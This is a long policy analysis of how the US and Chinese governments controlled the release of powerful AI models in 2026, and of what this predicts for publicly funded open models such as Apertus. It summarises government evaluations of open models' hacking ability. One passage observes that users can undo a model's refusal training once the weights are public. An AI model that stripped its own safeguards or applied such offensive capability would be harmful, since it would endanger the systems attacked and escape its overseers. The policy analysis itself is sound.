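Shevlane and Dafoe expected defenders to do best in software, so the backlog there supports their caution about other uses of AI. Publishing a flaw-finding model would help Mozilla, which can fix the flaws the model finds. It would help the maintainer of radare2 much less, because he already has more reports than he can easily handle, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

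### Releasing in stages or to selected users

A developer can also choose something between secrecy and a public download. Staged release gives more people access to a model over time, while tiered release gives different users different access at the same time. OpenAI staged GPT-2, publishing the larger versions months after the smaller ones. One of the students who replicated GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month. Waiting is useful only if defenders use the time, as Mozilla did.

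A government that stages a release can also still publish the weights it has held back, which is a reason to wait when nobody yet knows what a model can do. This reason weakens as other developers release models of similar ability, because attackers can use those instead.

Anthropic has combined the two approaches. It widened access to Mythos in June (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026) and had merged its access programmes into three tiers by October (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Vetted security professionals can use its strongest models with fewer safeguards (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). But because Anthropic keeps the weights, it can cut a user off, which a project that releases its weights cannot do.

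For open models that pass some threshold of danger, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only vetted researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet the people who use their records. But every approved user would hold a complete working copy, so a single leak would end the restriction. As an invented example, suppose 100 institutions have the file, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten institutions it is about 10 per cent. Access wide enough to be useful to science may therefore not stay restricted for long.

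Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model on someone else's computer and never receive the weights. Only the host could then leak the weights, and the host could change the rules or shut off access if the model proved dangerous. But users would again depend on the host, and Apertus's makers released its weights partly so that public administrations and others could run the model without depending on a vendor.

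## How do the United States and China control the release of powerful models?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both took steps to control the release of powerful AI models, nearly all of which were made by companies. These steps are evidence of what governments fear and which tools they use, but they don't yet show how a state treats a model it paid for. Neither government could attach conditions to a grant, as the NSF did with Adleman, so both used export law.

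### The American rule that spared published weights

In January 2025, during President Biden's last full week in office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule covering advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025) notes that the rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips.

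Officials exempted open-weight models because they thought the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the dangers, at least for the time being. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model. The controls would have loosened as open models improved, much like the licence tiers for satellite imagery. But this meant that anyone who published a stronger open model, including a company in Hangzhou, could have freed a whole class of closed American models from the licence requirement.

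The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those objections had little to do with published weights, so the withdrawal is almost no evidence of whether the administration agreed with the exemption for them.

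### An order, a directive and an unpublished framework

The administration returned to the subject in June 2026, after Mythos had shown how well a model could find software flaws. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary vetting of advanced models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what followed as a de facto licensing system.

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide. A French engineer working in California on a temporary visa needed the same permission as a bank in Frankfurt. Checking passports would not have been enough to identify foreign persons, because export law does not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign. The directive helps explain how voluntary vetting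 could come to work like a licence, since any company that considers refusing to have its next model vetted now knows that the department can interrupt its business with a letter.

The department later partly lifted the requirement. O'Brien reported that by then OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting new models to customers the administration had approved.

In August the administration completed a framework for testing models, but by mid-October it had not released the text. Conner says the questions this left open include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company can share its model with foreign governments.

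The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. If so, companies must submit closed models for testing but can publish open weights untested, even though only the closed models can be withdrawn after release. This is backwards on safety grounds alone, but it makes more sense as industrial policy. The strongest American models are closed, and most of the capable open ones are Chinese, so testing American open models would slow the weaker competitors in the open-model market without reducing downloads of Chinese models.

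American companies had also lobbied for open models. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and others published a joint statement, which Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, described as a response to American officials who wanted restrictions. The companies accepted that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. They argued that the government should deal with particular harms instead of banning the models, and that American leadership depends more on a strong, open and widely used AI industry than on owning any one frontier model. They also pointed out that closed models can be hacked or fail, which does more damage if everyone depends on a few of them.

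Several of the signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face hosts the downloads. But OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models, so its signature is harder to explain by self-interest. There is no public evidence on whether the statement influenced the exemption a few weeks later.

### Is using a model online an export?

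The June directive treated a conversation with a model on an American server as an export. Lawyers were disputing this within weeks.

American export law covers sending goods, software or technical information out of the country. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone in Frankfurt who asks Fable a question gets an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet was not exporting anything, because it did not send the customer any equipment, software or technology. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to cover remote access to controlled items, such as advanced chips. The House would have had little need for the bill if the law already covered such access.

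The best argument for the directive is that a foreign intelligence service could ask a model to find flaws in a power company's software without having the weights, and the government wants to prevent that. Some of the model's answers might also contain technical information that the export rules already control, and sending those answers abroad would be an ordinary export.

That second point supports a narrower rule than the department's. It would justify requiring a licence for certain answers, or for customers likely to ask for them, but the directive stopped foreigners from using Fable even to draft a letter. The critics seem to have the better argument about the wording of the law. The directive is easier to defend as policy, because the alternative was to restrict access to the model file while letting anyone use the model.

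### Are weights speech?

Publishing weights raises a different legal question, whether the First Amendment protects them. The export regulations generally do not apply to published technology and software, so to restrict open-weight models, the government would probably have to change the regulations and then defend the change against an argument like the one Bernstein made about encryption code.

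Supporters of protection can argue that weights are information, that researchers publish them alongside papers so that others can study them, and that requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. Opponents can reply that Bernstein wrote his code for other people to read, while nobody writes weights or can read them, and most people download them to run the model. But American courts protect recorded music, even though people can't read the numbers in a music file either.

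A 2001 ruling may help the government more than Bernstein's case helps developers. Film studios sued a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. A judge could treat the weights of a model that breaks into computers the same way. The government would still need to show that its restriction went no further than necessary, which would be hard if a comparable Chinese model were available to download.

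The speech argument is weaker against the June directive because Anthropic was selling access to its models and had no plans to publish the weights. Its customers could claim a right to receive the models' answers, but that differs from a right to publish.

Fear of losing in court might therefore be one reason American officials have been lenient with open models, but it is unlikely to be the main one. The officials who wrote the 2025 exemption gave economic reasons for it, and the department acted in June despite a weak legal position.

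Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if officials apply them at the right points. The most obvious of these is the supply of chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes the United States as undecided between bargaining with China over chips and computing power and strictly enforcing the controls on them, and predicts a policy somewhere in between.

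### Beijing's talks with its own companies

China has no equivalent of the Bernstein litigation. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) assumes that the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He therefore infers that officials did not consider openly releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), the limits might have covered both closed and open models. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak a company's AI technology, and restricting who could fund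 AI start-ups.

OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the commerce ministry asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of weights and transfers of important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still have used the models as an online service. The ministry also wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's best technology and start-ups. In April, China's planning agency had already told Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents.

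Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who concluded that this settled the matter, because Xi's next point was about security and controllability, and he closed with a call for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase about open source also comes from a 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's chatbots.

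Webster lists what China gains from open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring attention and investment to start-ups, undercut the prices of American rivals, and may steer customers to Chinese cloud companies. Users can also run them on their own hardware, which helps Chinese developers because American export controls leave them short of chips.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would end this, since the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and running the best models can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself is a more plausible trigger. A joint American and British government assessment had found that recent Chinese models still lagged significantly in offensive cyber ability, but RANE describes GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Both may be right, because finding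 a flaw is only one part of an attack. But if RANE is right, China had already allowed the publication of the kind of ability that led Washington to act in June.

### What the October draft would control

On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The ban would cover techniques for making pathogens more dangerous and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would require a licence.

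The text of Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This protects models published before the rules take effect, but not later ones. Some people quickly concluded from the proposal that China was closing its open models to the world, while others took open source to be exempt, but neither reading is quite right.

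In written answers to reporters (2026), a spokesperson for the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said that new open-source releases of AI technology would count as exports but qualify for automatic licences, with approval coming more or less as soon as the company reports the release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also interprets the proposal as exempting models already released and allowing future ones to get automatic permission.

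The same answers set out what counts as exporting a model. The question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs) | Not an export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export |
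| Installs it abroad on the company's own cloud | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Export, but qualifies for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, needs an ordinary licence |

The treatment of lightweight versions does not fit the ministry's own test, because a phone in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model holds a copy of the model's weights. Presumably officials think models this small are too weak to matter.

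### How large a model has to be

The announcement contains no thresholds for size or computing power, and the ministries put the technical definitions in an annex. Caixin reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, lists three indicators in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities that rank among the top ten in the world. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes top-ranked models as the target.

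Yuyuan Tantian does not explain whether a model must pass one of these tests or all three, and the difference is large. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each fragment of text. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Suppose one has 2.5 trillion weights but uses 50 billion for any given fragment, and trains on 40 trillion fragments:

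6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That model is over the size limit but needs about an eighth of the computing limit. A model trained on the same text that uses all of its 500 billion weights would be a quarter of the permitted size, but would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the computing limit. Neither model would be restricted if a model must meet every test, but both would be if one test is enough. Apertus, with 70 billion weights, would be far below the size limit.

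China's computing threshold is the same as the one in the American rule of January 2025. Both governments also added a relative test. The American rule tested for foreign availability, meaning whether a better model was already free to download. China uses a global ranking, so the fifth-best model in the world would stay restricted even if the four above it were open, although the ministry promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced.

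Some models would face controls regardless of size. Chinese law distinguishes "core data", which bears on national security and other vital state interests, from a wider category of "important data". According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft would ban the export of models trained on core data and restrict those trained on important data. It would also restrict AI agents above a certain performance level, and ban their export if they were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. These provisions could affect a public laboratory more than the size limits would, because a laboratory that works for the state is more likely to handle such data.

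### Registration, and what DeepSeek and MiniMax did

The ministries began asking for information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on a government website. This applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign party, including exports that were already under way. Companies must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

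On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed the registration and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called this an approval, which may be too strong, because the announcement requires companies to register but does not describe any official decision that follows. The form also suits a private sale better than an open release, since a company that publishes weights for anyone to download cannot name the recipient or the country.

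An outlet close to the state published the report about the two companies to calm fears of a ban. The report is good evidence that officials wanted open releases to continue that month, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a more dangerous model. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes a harder case. Z.ai made its new model available to download while the ministries were proposing to restrict AI that finds software flaws, a task its predecessor was good at. The ministry's answers leave unclear whether a general model with that ability would count as a restricted technology.

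Public comments closed on 15 November. The registration duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and the ministries set no date for it. In early December, Chinese developers were therefore still working with a draft, and the registration duty still applied unless the ministries had replaced it. Yuyuan Tantian reported in October that companies were by then mostly concerned with whether officials would give clearer operating guidance.

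### Two designs compared

The American directive restricted the use of closed models but not open ones. The Chinese draft leaves online use unrestricted but requires a licence to transfer the technology.

| | American directive, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One company | Every exporter of a listed technology |
| How it began | A letter with immediate effect | Talks with companies, then a month of public comment |
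| Models covered | Two, by name | Those that meet technical criteria |
| Foreigners using a model online | Needed a licence | Free |
| Publishing weights | Not covered | Automatic licence |

The main advantage of the American approach is that the government can enforce it. Anthropic runs the servers, so it could cut off access within hours and restore it when the department relented. The directive also blocked a route for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Chinese draft leaves that route open, because a foreign laboratory with online access to a restricted Chinese model can still collect its answers for training. The companies behind the July statement defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted the law to deal separately with people who use it to take a closed model's value unlawfully. But a government that wants to protect a lead should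 worry about distillation whether or not it is lawful.

However, the directive was crude. It cut off all of a company's customers because officials had written a condition the company could not meet, and it gave other developers no criteria for judging whether they might be next. It also encouraged foreigners to depend on models that Washington cannot switch off, such as GLM 5.2, which a customer who lost Fable in June could download and keep.

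The Chinese design avoids most of this. Companies can still sell access abroad, and they had a chance to object before the rules took effect. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions. Serving foreign customers online also helps security, because the company can see how they use the model and cut off those who misuse it.

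The draft's weakness is its automatic licence for published models. A company that wants to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers must apply for an ordinary licence and may not get it, but if it publishes the same model to the whole world, including that bank, permission is supposed to be automatic. The draft would therefore do more to stop a private sale, or the purchase of a start-up, than to prevent foreigners from obtaining a model.

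The ministry says its reason is to support open-source development. Yuyuan Tantian adds the safety argument that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so published weights allow many more people to look for dangers. That is true, but the same applies to people looking for ways to misuse the model.

Both governments sometimes favour friendly countries. Yuyuan Tantian presents the Chinese rules as objective and the same for every country, and contrasts them with an American habit of dividing the world into camps. But the Chinese ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. The American rule of January 2025 did sort countries by how far Washington trusted them, though the June directive made no exception for allies.

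The United States and China have similar worries about powerful models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Mythos alarmed Beijing as well and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. It adds that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Restrictions would affect their industries differently, though. American companies lead in closed models, which a government can restrict without cutting off anyone's downloads. Chinese companies have won their foreign users largely with cheap models that anyone can copy, so a ban on publishing weights would hurt China's own industry first.

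That could change if a Chinese laboratory took the lead. The existing catalogue gives a hint of this. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that China added methods of making lithium-ion batteries in July 2025, and takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. An automatic licence would be easy to turn into an ordinary one, because companies would already be reporting each release. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October proposal as Beijing letting the models out for now while making clear that it can stop them.

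## What do the precedents predict for state-funded open models?

The US and Chinese governments aimed their 2026 measures at models near the frontier. The best-known publicly funded models are well behind the frontier, so the governments that fund them have little reason to restrict them yet.

### How capable the public models are

The two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and audio, follows instructions better than the previous version and can reason before it answers. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement that Apertus was not about competing with private companies' frontier models (CSCS, 2026). The aim is an open alternative that organisations can inspect and adapt.

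*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September. Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, however, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is switching to Apertus to translate official documents, many of them sensitive. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested the model for a service answering residents' questions, had not yet used it in client projects. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family still did better than Apertus 1.5.

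In the Apertus team's own tests, Ibrahim reports, the original 70-billion-weight version was well behind similar open models in programming, mathematics and reasoning, which are the skills a model needs to find software flaws. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses and likes Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. However, the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, describes the model on its website as competitive with the top open models of its size.

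In the United States, the NSF is paying $75 million towards open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle non-profit that makes the Olmo family. Nvidia is adding $77 million, so slightly less than half the money is public. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out that Ai2 relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power and, unlike the Swiss project, is not under public control. Ai2 is a borderline case of a state-funded developer, but an important one because the American government has made it part of its AI policy.

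Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that the computers bought under this programme began work in May 2026. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. The largest has about a twenty-sixth as many weights as the larger Apertus model. Ai2 built them so that researchers could study how models learn, and nobody expects them to be able to break into computer systems.

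China's nearest equivalent is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute that has published its Intern models since 2023. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work built on Alibaba's open Qwen3. A state laboratory can save a lot of money by starting from a company's published weights, but anyone else can start from the same weights.

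### The gap between open and closed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In the first of two kinds of test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

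The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. In the main example, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

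AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, and because a model may stall there due to poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were cheaper to run. One long attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched.

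It is harder to say whether open models have kept pace since. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match them between August and November, but AISI warned that its figures could not predict this. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, nevertheless agrees with Western intelligence agencies that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Both can be right, because a model well behind the frontier may still greatly help a criminal who had nothing comparable before.

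AISI's comparison included no state-funded model, so any estimate of how such models compare is indirect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months across capabilities in general, not just hacking. If Apertus started two years behind the closed models, it was 16 to 20 months behind the best open ones. This estimate is rough because the two-year figure is one engineer's guess and version 1.5 has improved on the first version. But Apertus would have to be far better than he thought to be close to the best open or closed models.

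The computing behind it was also modest. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the download page for the smaller model, states that the larger one trained on 17 trillion fragments of text and other data. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment, that took:

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold in both the American rule of January 2025 and the Chinese draft is 10²⁶, about 14 times as much.

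### Has a public project withheld its weights?

No state-funded project is known to have withheld or restricted a model's weights on security grounds.

Anyone who wants the Apertus files must share a username and an email address and accept the licence and the acceptable use policy. The Swiss AI Initiative gives no security reason for these requirements. It also urges users to download new weights every six months, because it updates the model to honour requests to delete personal data. The closest the team comes to a security restriction is withholding the criteria for its manual tests of dangerous uses.

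This is only weak evidence that governments won't restrict public models, since none has yet been capable enough to worry them. There might also be no public record if a team decided against training a dangerous model or removed a capability before release.

### Models that trail free rivals will stay open

A government that closes a model gains almost nothing if its rivals can download a better one. Officials have sometimes written this reasoning into rules. The Commerce Department bases its resolution limit for American satellite images of Israel on what foreign companies sell, and its January 2025 AI rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Domestic users, such as Ticino's translators, would also object if a government closed a public model.

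The EU's treatment of Copernicus is the strongest evidence against this prediction. The sharpest pictures from its Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, and companies sell pictures more than thirty times finer, but the EU still delayed some Sentinel-2 pictures in 2026. One explanation is that Planet and Vantor were withholding their sharper pictures of the region at the same time, which made the free ones more valuable. A 10-metre picture is also good enough to find a tanker. The United States had asked for the restrictions too, and an ally's request can matter more than whether the restriction works.

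The prediction therefore has to account for which other models people can get at the time. If the better free models disappeared, a mediocre state-funded model could become worth restricting without having improved.

### Restrictions will fall first on new versions and particular abilities

Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so a worried government has to concentrate on future releases. Narrow restrictions also provoke less opposition. In 2011 the American biosecurity board asked two journals to leave out some details, but did not ask influenza researchers in general to stop publishing. The June 2026 directive named two Anthropic models, and the Chinese draft lists the discovery of software flaws as a separate technology.

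Removing an ability from a model is harder than removing a methods section from a paper. A model can find flaws largely because of the same skill with code that makes it useful to programmers. Training the model to refuse would not solve this, since users can undo that training. A restriction meant for one ability would therefore often block the release of the whole new version. Older versions, and smaller models like Olmicro, could stay available.

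Congress skipped narrow measures in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act made an entire field secret by default, and soon kept even research on fusion power closed. But Congress passed it a year after Hiroshima, when nobody doubted what the technology could do. If an open model caused a disaster before any government had restricted one, legislators might well skip the narrow measures again.

### Researchers or funders will act before lawmakers

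Physicists were withholding papers on fission six years before Congress passed a law on the subject. Anthropic likewise restricted its Mythos model before the American government acted. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from the EU's computer security team, CERT-EU, describes how Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly after the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in decades-old code. The American executive order and the export directive came two months later.

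In cryptography, the legal threats came two or three years before the NSF attached conditions to Adleman's grant. Most of the researchers resisted throughout. They believed publication made people safer, whereas the physicists of 1940 feared a particular enemy that was winning a war.

The people who build fully open models sound more like the cryptographers. When the NSF announced its support for Ai2, the institute's chief executive called fully open AI "a necessity". The Apertus team is harder to classify because it is just as committed to openness but has tested its models for dangerous uses. It might well notice a dangerous ability before any ministry did.

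This prediction is easier for a public project to satisfy than it looks, because the state is the funder, and a phone call from a science ministry asking for a delay would count as restraint by a funder. A harder test is whether the team would delay a release before anyone in government asked, and the precedents are divided on that.

### Allies will lose access along with rivals

Everyone can get a published model, so a government that stops publication also cuts off its allies, at least until officials set up a way to choose who gets access. They could not do this quickly for the H5N1 details. In 1946 Congress barred sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, and the June 2026 directive made no exception for allies.

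European banks faced this kind of restriction before any government ordered it. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg story from May, describes banks under pressure to fix flaws that AI could find, but without access to Mythos, the model best at finding them. Mistral, a French company, was in talks with them about a substitute.

Allied intelligence agencies have often kept more access to closed research than others have. GCHQ told the NSA about public-key cryptography while concealing it from British companies and universities. Congress also restored Britain's access to American weapons information in 1958. A government that closed a public model might share it with allied agencies within days, yet leave an allied hospital without it for a year. The prediction that allies will lose access is therefore much safer for their banks, hospitals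 and universities than for their intelligence agencies.

### Controls will loosen when foreign equivalents appear

Foreign competition helped loosen American limits on satellite images, and Kurchatov's lecture helped open fusion research. But governments can be slow to respond. The 2-metre limit on images of Israel remained for almost twenty years after the first satellites that could take sharper images appeared.

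Delays like that would matter more for AI because rivals catch up faster. Suppose a government closes a model and reviews the decision once a year, as with the temporary conditions on satellites. If a foreign equivalent becomes free to download after six months, the restriction will continue for another six months, depriving the country's own users of the model without keeping the capability from rivals. Checking for foreign equivalents should be easier than it was for satellite images, because officials can download a rival model and test it. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and published the results the month after the model's release.

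Encryption is the clearest counterexample. President Clinton exempted it from the usual test of foreign availability. When he relaxed the controls in 2000, he was also under pressure from software companies, Congress and the courts. A public laboratory has no export sales to lose and few lobbyists, so controls on its models might last longer than those on a company's.

### What would prove the predictions wrong

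Nobody can fully test any of these predictions until a government wants to restrict a public model. For each prediction, the table gives an observation that would count heavily against it and a rough judgement of how likely it is to hold.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models that trail free rivals stay open | A government blocks a public model while anyone can still download a better one for the same tasks | High |
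| New versions and particular abilities come first | The first restriction on a public project stops all its releases, including harmless ones | Fairly high, unless a disaster comes first |
| Researchers or funders act before lawmakers | A law or export order blocks a release that neither the team nor its funder had tried to delay | High for funders, about even for the team alone |
| Allies lose access too | Companies and universities in allied countries keep the same access as those at home | Fairly high, but low for allied intelligence agencies |
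| Controls loosen when equivalents appear | A government keeps a model closed for more than a year after its own testers find an equal that is free to download | Moderate |

The first prediction has the most support but is the least informative, because every state-funded model so far trails free rivals. The fifth is most worth watching, because if it proves wrong, a restriction that officials describe as temporary could last for many years.

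### The case that openness is itself strategic

All five predictions assume that a state loses an advantage by publishing, but many officials think it gains one. The NSF presented its grant to Ai2 as a way to produce leading open models that strengthen American "global AI dominance". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted American open models to set the standard for companies and researchers worldwide. If foreign engineers learn their trade using American models and build products around them, American firms gain customers and American researchers gain collaborators. Chinese officials have similar hopes for Chinese models.

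A small country may care more about independence than influence. With Apertus, Ticino does not have to send migrants' documents to a foreign company for translation. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Switzerland gets this benefit however many other countries use Apertus, whereas most of the advantages in the earlier cases depended on a rival not having them. A state that mainly wants independence gains nothing by closing its model to others, as long as their use of it does no harm.

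A state that funds an open model gains little power over the countries that use it. AISI counts it as a benefit of open weights that the provider cannot change or withdraw them. AI Singapore, a national programme that adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, can keep using its version whatever the Swiss decide. An open American model that became the world's standard would likewise bring the United States prestige and sales, but no way to cut anyone off. The United States had much more direct power over Ukraine's access to satellite images. Some countries may adopt an open model precisely because its maker has so little power over them.

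Ai2 also argues that openness reduces waste. It estimates that, in some cases, experiments account for 82 per cent of a training effort and the final model for the rest. Companies usually keep the results of those experiments private, so other laboratories repeat them. If a project publishes everything, other laboratories can skip much of that work. This is a good reason for a public funder to insist on openness, but a rival's laboratory would save just as much work.

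The usual reply is that these arguments hold only below some level of danger. AISI accepts the benefits, but says that publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates a risk of misuse that nobody can reverse. The Swiss project faces this trade-off too. In October, Ibrahim (2026) observed in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that models like Apertus could help defend against faster cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities.

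Governments have so far tolerated a good deal of danger in AI models. ICTjournal's *Mistral dévoile ML4, solide en cybersécurité mais plus en retrait en programmation* (2026) reported that Mistral's Large 4 did particularly well on cybersecurity tests. Mistral offered the model online on 6 October and promised in its release notes to open the weights soon. Large 4 is a company's model, but no European government is known to have objected.

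The reply is convincing, but a fixed danger threshold would soon be out of date, because the harm a release can add depends on what is already freely available. A public model as good as GLM-5.2 would have given attackers something new in May 2026 but very little in July, once GLM-5.2 itself was available. And if criminals can download a capable Chinese model while European banks cannot get Mythos, withholding a good European model mostly hurts the banks, which could have used it for defence. This argument is much weaker for biology, where a new model might supply a missing step towards a dangerous pathogen and nobody can send out a patch.

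American policy may run into this problem first. The government wants Ai2 and others to produce the world's leading open models. If they succeed, those models will be better than any model already freely available, so publishing them will add the most danger.

### Apertus at its present level

If the Swiss government closed Apertus now, it would not delay its rivals, since they can download better models from several companies. Ticino, Bajour and AI Singapore could keep their present copies but would lose access to improvements. Even if that harm were small, closing the model would bring no benefit to outweigh it, so the precedents clearly suggest that the government would leave it open.

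That would probably still be true of Apertus 2.0, which the team plans to release in 2027. If it halved the original two-year gap, it would be a year behind the best closed models. Open models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, so Apertus would still be four to eight months behind the best open ones.

Apertus is safe from closure partly because the Chinese government lets Chinese companies publish their models, which make up most of the capable free ones. Apertus could lose this protection if China replaced its automatic licences with ordinary ones and Western companies also stopped releasing weights. It would then rise in the rankings of free models, but slowly, because the older Chinese models would remain in circulation.

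Switzerland could also receive a request from an ally, as the EU did over Copernicus. It belongs to neither the EU nor NATO and might refuse. But its public supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, and the next one probably will too, which would give Washington leverage.

### A public model that leads the world in finding flaws

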